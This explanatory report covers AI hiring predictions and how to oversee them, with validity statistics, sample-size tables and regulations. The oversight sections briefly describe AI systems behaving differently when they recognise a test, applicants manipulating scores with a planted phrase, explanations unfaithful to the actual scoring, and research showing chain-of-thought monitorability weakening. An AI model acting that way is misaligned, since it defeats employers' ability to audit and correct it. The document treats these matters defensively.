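In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether an expert or a formula makes better predictions from the same information about a person. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call the two methods clinical and mechanical. People using the clinical method weigh the facts informally and sometimes discuss them, while those using the mechanical method follow a fixed procedure, such as an equation.

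Formulas have usually predicted at least as well as people. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled studies of health and behaviour and found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

The best evidence on hiring comes from Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*. They combined 25 samples in which researchers had compared experts and formulas on the same outcome. These are the average correlations, without corrections for unreliable outcomes or range restriction:

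| Outcome | Samples | Experts | Formula | Formula on new applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | .28 | .44 | .40 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | .36 | .42 | .36 |
| Results in job training | 2 | .16 | .31 | .31 |
| Grades | 6 | .48 | .58 | .56 |
| Other academic results | 3 | .46 | .47 | .46 |

The last column is the fairest to compare with the experts because it allows for a formula fitting the people used to build it better than it will fit anyone else. On that basis, formulas were clearly better than experts at predicting job performance, training results and grades, and no better at predicting advancement or other academic results. With a rating reliability of .60, the figures for job performance would rise to .36 for experts and .52 for formulas.

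The experts knew the jobs and organisations and often had more information than the formula used, but the formula's original correlation with job performance was higher in all nine samples, though in one the difference was only .39 versus .37. The evidence is thin in places, because the training figures cover 188 people and one of the job performance comparisons pairs averages from two separate meta-analyses, so the experts and the formula may not have had the same information. Experts also sometimes predicted better than the formula. In a sample of 38 students, faculty ratings correlated .74 with later academic results, compared with .54 for the formula.

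### Why consistency matters so much

Kuncel and colleagues explain the gap with the lens model, which divides an expert's accuracy into parts. If experts have no insight that the formula lacks, it reduces to:

expert's validity = formula's validity × quality of weights × consistency

The quality of weights is how closely the expert's usual way of weighing the facts agrees with the formula. Consistency is how closely the expert's actual marks follow that usual way. If these figures are .90 and .70 and the formula's validity is .44, the expert's validity is .44 × .90 × .70, or about .28. A rule that applied the expert's usual weights to everyone would have a validity of about .40.

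Studies have repeatedly found that a model of an expert predicts better than the expert. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, notes the same result in Kleinberg and colleagues' bail data, where a model trained to predict judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges.

The expert's insight could make up for their inconsistency, but in the example, the part of their marks that the usual weights don't explain would have to correlate about .25 with the part of performance that the formula misses. According to research that Kuncel and colleagues cite, that correlation is usually zero or very small.

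Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, tested how much consistency alone helps in predicting job performance. Psychologists had rated 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies on seven qualities, such as leadership and motivation, and then given each candidate an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel replaced the overall rating with totals of the same seven ratings, some with weights a computer chose at random. They repeated the random versions 10,000 times and compared every version with supervisors' ratings of job performance.

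| How the seven ratings were combined | Company A (231 people) | Company B, sample 1 (195) | Company B, sample 2 (421) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologist's overall judgment | .17 | .16 | .13 |
| New random weights for each candidate | .09 | .16 | .12 |
| One set of random weights for everyone | .18 | .34 | .24 |
| Plain sum | .19 | .33 | .22 |
| Best-fitting weights | .25 | .40 | .30 |

At Company B, all 10,000 sets of random weights beat the psychologists when each set stayed the same for all candidates. At Company A, 77% did, but the average lead was tiny. Each run used the same people, so the repetitions don't make the samples larger. The best-fitting weights also look better than they should, because Yu and Kuncel chose and tested them on the same candidates.

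The random weights worked because they were all positive and good candidates tend to do well on several qualities. If seven ratings all correlate .50 with one another, a total with random positive weights will typically correlate about .98 with the plain sum. The choice of weights therefore changes the ranking very little, but using different weights for different candidates makes their totals hard to compare.

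The psychologists made the seven ratings, so these results don't show that they were useless. The results support using people to collect information and a rule to combine it. An expert may also notice something rare and decisive that no rule includes, such as a forged certificate. Yu and Kuncel accept this, but argue that people tend to see such warning signs too often.

Some formulas do worse than people. *Man and machine* describes a comparison in which a risk score for defendants awaiting trial made more mistakes than judges did and recommended harsher treatment. The employer should therefore test its own checklist rather than assume that any rule will do. A plain sum of a few relevant qualifications is a good starting point, because 200 recruits are too few to estimate many weights well.

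### Where language models fit in

A language model is an algorithm, but like a human expert, it may not give the same fact the same weight each time it reads a whole application and produces an overall score.

In recent studies, language models have mostly done worse than statistical models trained on past outcomes. *REACT-LLM* (2025) tested 15 language models on seven clinical prediction tasks against standard machine learning methods, including logistic regression. A language model beat the best standard method on only one measure of one task, and most were about 10% to 20% behind. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) used survey data on 64,000 people in 64 countries. Simple regressions' predictions of people's reported life satisfaction were off by 1.37 points on average, and all four language models were off by more.

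The results on reoffending are similar. Zhang and Coston cite a comparison in which language models generally did worse than both traditional models and people. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) found that a language model's forecasts of reoffending explained nothing beyond the facts already on record.

Language models also trailed human experts at predicting how real classroom problems turned out. In *Edustories* (2026), the experts were right 57% to 64% of the time and the language models 46% to 58%. The best model, Qwen-3-30B, did about as well as the weaker experts.

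Many of the models in these studies were small or are now old, so the gaps may have closed. Several of the tests gave the models little more than a table of facts, which a regression trained on thousands of outcomes can use well. None of the tests measured job performance.

A language model may be more useful for turning conversation or text into ratings that a formula can use. Aka and colleagues tried this with past records of 4,372 candidates for 183 roles. They trained a statistical model on half the candidates and tested it on the other half. The model predicted whether a candidate would pass a final interview with a person, which is only a stand-in for doing the job well. Adding ratings from an AI interview raised the AUROC from .62 to .79 for junior candidates and from .78 to .86 for others.

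The employer could test this idea on its stored applications. It could ask the AI to rate several qualities separately, add up the ratings, and compare the total with the AI's overall score and with a checklist that needs no AI.

### How many recruits a comparison needs

With 200 recruits, a correlation of .20 has a 95% confidence interval of about .06 to .33. A difference between two selectors is easier to detect when both score the same people, because an unusually lucky or unlucky group affects both. The table gives the number of recruits needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. The middle column assumes the two selectors' scores correlate at .50.

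| Correlations with ratings | Both score the same recruits | Each scores different recruits |
|---|---|---|
| .20 and .25 | 2,900 | 5,700 for each |
| .20 and .30 | 720 | 1,370 for each |
| .20 and .40 | 170 | 320 for each |

The employer could detect a doubling of validity with this year's recruits. But distinguishing a validity of .25 from .20 would take about 2,900 recruits, or more than 14 years at 200 a year, and the AI would change in that time. Several employers could pool their results if they used the same version of the AI for similar jobs. Averaging two equally reliable supervisors' ratings of each recruit would also help, reducing the number needed to about 2,300.

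Failing to find a difference doesn't show that two selection methods are equally good. If the AI and the checklist both correlated .20 with the ratings of 200 recruits, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the correlations would run from about −.14 to .14. The checklist could be much worse than the AI or much better. It would then be reasonable to choose the one that costs less and is easier to explain to applicants.

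### The price of imperfect labels

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) measured how much extra testing unreliable labels can require. A developer testing an AI agent wants to know when it is safe to stop looking for new kinds of failure. The paper's method stops testing once it can show, with 95% confidence, that the next session has less than a 10% chance of revealing a new kind of failure.

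In their test, Li and colleagues drew repeated samples from 4,961 records of AI agents doing programming work. A weaker AI, GPT-5.6 Luna, labelled each session a success or a failure and was right 81.56% of the time. Relying on its labels alone could make an agent look safer than it was, because some failures would be counted as successes. The researchers therefore tried two ways of checking some of the labels against the correct ones.

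| Labels | Sessions needed | Correct labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 3,045 | 3,045 |
| AI labels, with checks concentrated on uncertain cases | 6,291 | 3,297 |
| AI labels, with a random tenth checked | 8,943 | 896 |

The imperfect labels doubled or nearly tripled the number of sessions. Random checks still required about 70% fewer correct labels than having every label correct. Ignoring the cost of the AI labels, they would reduce the total cost if a correct label cost more than about 2.7 times as much as a session. Concentrating checks on uncertain cases took more sessions and more correct labels than having every label correct, though Li and colleagues used simple settings that they expect others to improve. The "correct" labels came from a stronger AI, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the experiment measures the effect of disagreeing with that model.

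For the employer, by contrast, each extra case means hiring another person and paying them for a year, while a second supervisor's rating takes perhaps an hour. The employer should usually improve the ratings it has before waiting for more recruits.

### What a weak predictor is worth

Even a weak predictor can be valuable when an employer makes many decisions. The psychologist Hubert Brogden showed that if performance rises in a straight line with the score, the average benefit is easy to calculate:

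average gain in performance = validity × average standard score of those hired

A standard score is how many standard deviations someone's score is above the applicants' average. If scores follow a bell curve, the top fifth have an average standard score of 1.40. If the validity is .32, hiring them would raise average performance by .45 standard deviations compared with hiring at random.

In 1939 H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables for estimating how many of the people hired will turn out well. The last column below shows how many recruits perform better than the median applicant would, assuming that both scores and performance follow bell curves.

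| Validity | Average gain from hiring the top fifth, in standard deviations | Recruits above the applicant median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| .20 | .28 | 61% |
| .32 | .45 | 68% |
| .50 | .70 | 78% |
| 1.00 | 1.40 | 100% |

The benefit depends heavily on how selective the employer can be. If it had to hire 800 of the 1,000 applicants, the same AI would raise average performance by only .11 standard deviations. The confidence interval for the AI's validity is also wide, from .10 to .51, so the gain from hiring the top fifth could be anywhere from about .14 to .71 standard deviations.

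Suppose that one standard deviation of performance is worth $10,000 a year. Hiring the top 200 by the AI's scores would then be worth about $900,000 a year more than hiring at random, before the cost of the AI. But few employers hire at random. If the alternative is a checklist with a validity of .28, the AI's advantage falls to about $112,000 a year. The $10,000 is a guess, and both estimates rise or fall in proportion to it.

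The less valid selector may still be worth keeping. If the AI and the checklist have validities of .32 and .28 and their scores correlate at .50, the best combination has a validity of .35. That would raise the gain from .45 to .49 standard deviations, and adding a checklist costs almost nothing.

These figures are averages over many people, and the AI is much less reliable about any one person. If it scores one applicant above another, the higher scorer will perform better only about 60% of the time. Of the 200 people with the highest scores, about 136 would perform above the applicant median and 64 below it. About 364 of the 800 people turned away would also have performed above the median.

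## Setting oversight when measurable accuracy is limited

Even if the hypothetical employer's AI beats a checklist on average, it will misjudge hundreds of applicants. Most of those mistakes are unavoidable, but some may come from faults the employer could fix, and a year of supervisors' ratings is a poor way to find those faults.

### Faults that outcomes can't reveal

Suppose a software error makes the AI give one applicant in twenty a random score. The correlation between its scores and the ratings would fall from .20 to .19. Even if the employer knew the correct figure was .20, it would need about 73,000 rated recruits for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. At 200 recruits a year, that would take more than 360 years. Scoring the same applications twice could expose the error in a day, because the random scores would change.

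Bias against a small group affects the correlation even less. Suppose 15 of the 1,000 applicants trained abroad and would work as well as anyone else, but the AI takes 10 points off their scores. If the employer hired the top 200 by score, it would hire about three of the 15 without the penalty, but only about one such applicant every two years with it. Even if every applicant had a rating, the correlation between the AI's scores and the ratings would only drop from .200 to .199, and detecting that would take about 3.4 million ratings. Hiring rates are a more sensitive check, although a fair selector would also hire none of the 15 about 4% of the time.

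Someone who manipulates the AI can keep the number of cases small. Suppose five applicants a year learn a phrase that guarantees a top score, and that they are no better than the average applicant. If all 200 high scorers were honest, about 64 would still perform below the applicant median. If five of the 200 had used the phrase, the expected number would be about 65.

Rare disasters are hard to rule out for a similar reason. A fault that affects one case in 1,000 has only an 18% chance of affecting any of the 200 recruits. If none of them is a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

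Outcomes can reveal large faults, but only if somebody checks them. In 2017, the health technology company Epic released a tool to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) recount in *Against Predictive Optimization* that Epic reported an AUROC of .76 to .83 and that hundreds of American hospitals adopted the tool. A 2021 study found an AUROC of .63. According to Liu and colleagues, the tool missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients.

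### What human reviewers add

The usual safeguard is to have a person review the AI's decisions, which helps only if that person can tell when the AI is wrong. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists with opposing views of expert intuition, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that it can be trusted only when the situation offers regular clues to what will happen and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

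Hiring offers little of that feedback, because rejected applicants have no job performance to check and recruits aren't rated for a year. Suppose a recruiter hires ten people a year whom the AI scored low, and 60% of them do well compared with 70% of other recruits. The recruiter would need about 170 of these hires, or 17 years, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Studies of real overrides suggest that most do harm. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Recruits stayed about 15% longer after the test was introduced, but managers who more often went against its recommendations hired people who left sooner. Length of stay is only one measure of a good recruit. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90%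 of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better and seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked.

People can also catch an AI's errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova examined a child welfare hotline whose software had sometimes displayed the wrong risk score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), they report that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault.

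A reviewer needs only a little extra information to be useful. Suppose a recruiter moves every applicant's score up or down, typically by 5 points. If these changes have nothing to do with performance, they lower the AI's corrected validity from .32 to .29. If the changes are unrelated to the AI's scores, they need to correlate only about .08 with performance to keep validity at .32. A recruiter who has phoned a former manager could easily reach that correlation, but one who has only reread the application and formed a different impression may not, because people usually add little insight beyond what a formula captures.

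The employer should therefore let recruiters override the AI based on facts it didn't have, and require them to write those facts down. It should also check how often overrides happen. A rate near zero may mean recruiters approve everything. At the other extreme, Liu and colleagues describe a trial in which randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool for matching jobseekers to training and employment programmes and largely ignored it.

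### Whether weak predictions should decide anything

Wang and colleagues argue that developers should have to justify any system that uses machine learning to predict individuals' futures and makes decisions about them based on those predictions. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and chose eight systems for closer study, including ones for hiring, bail and child welfare. They found at least partial evidence of the same seven problems in all eight. These include weak prediction, predicting the wrong outcome, failing to give people a way to contest decisions, and rewarding applicants who game the system. Since developers promote these systems as accurate, fair and efficient, Wang and colleagues conclude that a system that falls short of those claims is not a legitimate way to make decisions.

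One of their examples is a proposal to use predicted deaths to decide who gets a new hip or knee. Passing over the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk would avoid 10,512 operations on people who would soon die. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, so nearly four in five postponements would be based on a wrong prediction. The researchers who proposed this count the operations that would go to other patients as a benefit.

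The opposing view is that weak prediction is a problem whether a person or an AI decides. The employer has to turn down 800 people, and a recruiter will also reject many who would have done well. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment can be noisy, costly and biased. If the AI makes fewer mistakes than the recruiters, an employer that refuses to use it will make more. Some systems have improved results as well as predictions. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advisers who used student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points.

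A better average record isn't enough to decide how much oversight an AI needs, because the AI can make the same mistake everywhere it is used. Suppose five employers each have a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular applicant. If their recruiters decide independently, the chance that all five reject that person is about 3%. If all five use the same AI with the same cut-off, the chance is 50%. Wang and colleagues think hiring decisions need less justification than bail decisions, because applicants can usually try other companies with different criteria. That reason is much weaker if those companies buy the same AI.

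A third position makes permission depend on the stakes, whether a mistake can be undone, and whether people can appeal. Wang and colleagues partly agree. They would demand far less justification from a travel agency predicting who wants a holiday than from a court predicting who will reoffend. They also demand more from public bodies, and for decisions that impose a burden rather than offer an opportunity.

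This third position is the most useful for the employer. Weak prediction alone can't settle the choice between an AI and a recruiter who predicts no better, but it limits which decisions a score can justify. A score with a validity of .32 is a reasonable basis for deciding whom to interview first for a clerical job, but a poor one for barring someone from an occupation or keeping them in jail. None of the 40 works that Zhao and Wei reviewed establishes that an AI can safely make final hiring decisions alone.

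As an alternative, Wang and colleagues suggest a partial lottery, in which an organisation chooses at random among people who meet a minimum standard. The employer could shortlist the 400 applicants with the highest AI scores and draw 200 of them by lot. Average performance would be .31 standard deviations higher than with random hiring, compared with .45 from hiring the top 200. If a standard deviation of performance is worth $10,000 a year, the lottery would cost about $280,000 a year. In return, 200 more people would have a chance of being hired, and the employer would learn how applicants with middling scores perform. Drawing the 200 from the top 250 would reduce the cost to about $80,000 a year. Wang and colleagues doubt that lotteries suit decisions such as bail, where equal treatment matters more.

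### What each safeguard can catch

| Measure | Faults it can catch | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logged decisions | Unannounced model changes; sudden shifts in scores or overrides | Wrong decisions that look normal |
| Seeded test cases | Known types of error, including rare ones; inattentive reviewers | Errors nobody thought to test for |
| Random audits and admissions | Common errors; good applicants the AI scores low | Rare errors; bad luck mistaken for error |
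| Abstention | Cases with too little evidence | Confident mistakes |
| Appeals | Wrong facts about a person | Undeserved high scores; rejections nobody questions |
| Limits on scale | None, but they contain the damage | All faults, unless the employer uses other checks |
| Stopping rules | Any fault that moves a measure the employer tracks | Faults that move none of them |

The records the employer keeps for later evaluation can also serve as the log. To guard against tampering, the people who can change the AI's settings should not be able to edit the log.

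Seeded cases are invented applications with a known right answer, which the employer mixes in with the real ones. When each mistake is obvious, they reveal faults far more efficiently than outcomes do. If a fault produces a visibly wrong answer in one case in twenty, 59 random test cases have a 95% chance of revealing it. A fault that affects one case in 1,000 would take about 3,000 for the same chance, although a handful would be enough if the tester guessed what triggers it. Seeded cases must look like real ones, because an AI that can recognise a test may behave differently during it. After telling recruiters that such tests take place, the employer can also plant wrong AI recommendations to see whether they notice.

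In a random audit, a second person reads a sample of applications without seeing the AI's score. This can catch a common failure that nobody predicted, such as missing qualifications listed on the second page. It can't show how well rejected applicants would have done the job, which requires hiring some of them. Mansouri illustrates how little existing records may show about severe errors. Suppose outcomes are recorded for a quarter of all cases, and half of those are successes. A model that always predicts failure and one that always predicts success are equally accurate on the recorded cases. If all the unrecorded cases would have been failures, the first model is wrong in only an eighth of all cases and the second in seven-eighths. If they would all have been successes, the figures are reversed.

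Abstention means sending a case to a person when the AI lacks evidence. Abstaining more often can add work without removing many errors, since the strictest rule in Alsayed's final test mostly withheld decisions that had agreed with the reference judgments. The extra work is worthwhile only if the person judges those cases better than the AI would.

Appeals can catch errors that affect a single person, because applicants know their own histories. Wang and colleagues say that people need to see the data about them, understand why they got the result and have an accessible way to correct mistakes. None of the eight systems they studied seemed to provide this adequately. They also cite the Dutch welfare scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents of fraud and the cabinet resigned. Appeals cost money, but if 5% of the employer's 800 rejected applicants appealed and each case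 took half an hour, reviewing them all would take 20 hours.

Limiting how widely an AI is used gives the other measures time to work. The employer could use the AI in one department for the first year, or let it score only half of the applicants. A vendor could have a few clients test a new version before releasing it to the rest.

A stopping rule is useful only if someone has the authority to switch the AI off and the evidence arrives quickly. Suppose the AI normally fails 1% of seeded cases and the employer runs 100 a month. A rule to switch it off after five failures in a month would raise a false alarm about once every 24 years. If the failure rate rose to 5%, there would be a 92% chance of triggering the rule within three months.

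### Reading the AI's reasons

A language model can also explain its scores, and reviewers can check the explanations. If it marks an applicant down for lacking a driving licence that appears on the form, the mistake is obvious. If the reason looks sensible, the employer can test it by adding the licence and scoring the application again. If the score doesn't change, that suggests the stated reason had little to do with the result. A higher score shows that the licence matters, though other things the AI didn't mention may matter too.

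Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) consider monitoring this text a promising way to detect an AI's intention to misbehave. They warn that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that changes in how companies develop models could make it less useful.

Recent evidence suggests that the warning was justified. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The institute has tracked the properties that make this possible when testing the most advanced models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that many of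 those properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

A month earlier, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had identified two likely causes. Models that predict text better can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and some later training can make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. OpenAI calls these imperfect measures of monitorability but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

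Much of this research concerns AI agents that carry out long tasks, and an AI that scores application forms has far less opportunity to cause harm. But the employer shouldn't assume that a newer model's explanations will be a better guide to its scores. Checks of what the AI does, such as changing one fact in an application and rescoring it, don't depend on the AI explaining its scores honestly.

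### What the rules require

US federal, New York and European rules differ in how much they rely on outcomes. Under the US Uniform Guidelines of 1978, an employer whose selection method disproportionately excludes a protected group must generally carry out a formal validation study to show that the method relates to the job. One way to show this is with a statistically significant correlation between the method's results and a measure of job performance. With 200 recruits, a correlation of about .14 or more would be significant. The invented employer's .20 would pass, but so would the .20 of the AI that had learned a manager's fondness for athletes, even though that AI's true validity was .10. The guidelines tell employers to watch for biased performance measures, but a significance test can't detect that bias.

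When the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) rejected these guidelines in a June 2026 opinion, it also sought to make hiring methods easier to defend. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports that the opinion would treat standard practices such as aptitude tests as legitimate unless someone proves otherwise. Workers would have to show that a specific policy caused a disparity and that an equally effective alternative exists. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) says that the opinion lacks the force of law, so employers can still be liable. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review.

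The opinion places the burden of proof almost exactly opposite to where Wang and colleagues would. This matters a great deal when the evidence is weak. Distinguishing a validity of .25 from .20 takes about 2,900 recruits, so whichever side must prove that two methods are equally effective will usually fail.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of certain automated hiring tools, but the audits don't need outcome data. An independent auditor must check the tool within the year before an employer uses it, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, or how often it scores them above the median. The audit can reveal a large disparity quickly, but a tool that scored everyone at random would usually pass. The auditor may also leave out a category that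 makes up less than 2% of the data, such as 15 of 1,000 applicants. The law covers only tools that carry substantial weight in the decision, so an employer that treats the score as one equal factor among several may fall outside it.

The European Union's AI Act treats hiring systems as high-risk. Their providers must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and declare how they measured it. They must also design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and override or stop it. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties for hiring systems to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

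The accuracy duty is hard to apply without a reliable outcome to check the AI against. A provider could report 90% agreement with past recruiters, but that would be weak evidence of whether the AI finds good workers. The oversight duty depends on the overseer being able to recognise a bad decision, which recruiters get little chance to learn. Alsayed notes that the Act sets no specific threshold for how much evidence an individual interview recommendation needs.

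### A statement for the employer's AI

The employer can meet its needs better by writing a statement of what it knows about the AI than by following any of these rules. A manager should be able to read the statement in a few minutes, and an outside analyst should be able to recalculate every figure in it. The employer should issue a new statement for each version of the model.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
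| Permitted use | Helps recruiters decide whom to interview; may not reject anyone alone |
| Outcome | One supervisor's rating after a year |
| Raw result | Correlation of .20 among 200 recruits; 95% confidence interval of .06 to .33 |
| Corrections | .26 after correcting for unreliable ratings (reliability of .60, from published research); .25 after correcting for range restriction (U ratio of 1.25, from the employer's own records); .32 after both |
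| Range | .10 to .51 from sampling error; .30 to .36 if the ratings' reliability is between .65 and .45 |
| Ceiling | The best possible forecast from the same forms would probably show a correlation of .26 to .57 with these ratings |
| Comparison | None yet with recruiters or a checklist; 200 recruits could reliably reveal only a large difference, such as .40 against .20 |
| Safeguards | Monthly seeded cases; a random audit; appeals; a named manager who can stop the AI |
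| Unknown | Whether the ratings reflect the work; whether the AI and the supervisors share a bias; how the 800 rejected applicants would have done; whether rare faults exist; how recruits perform after the first year |
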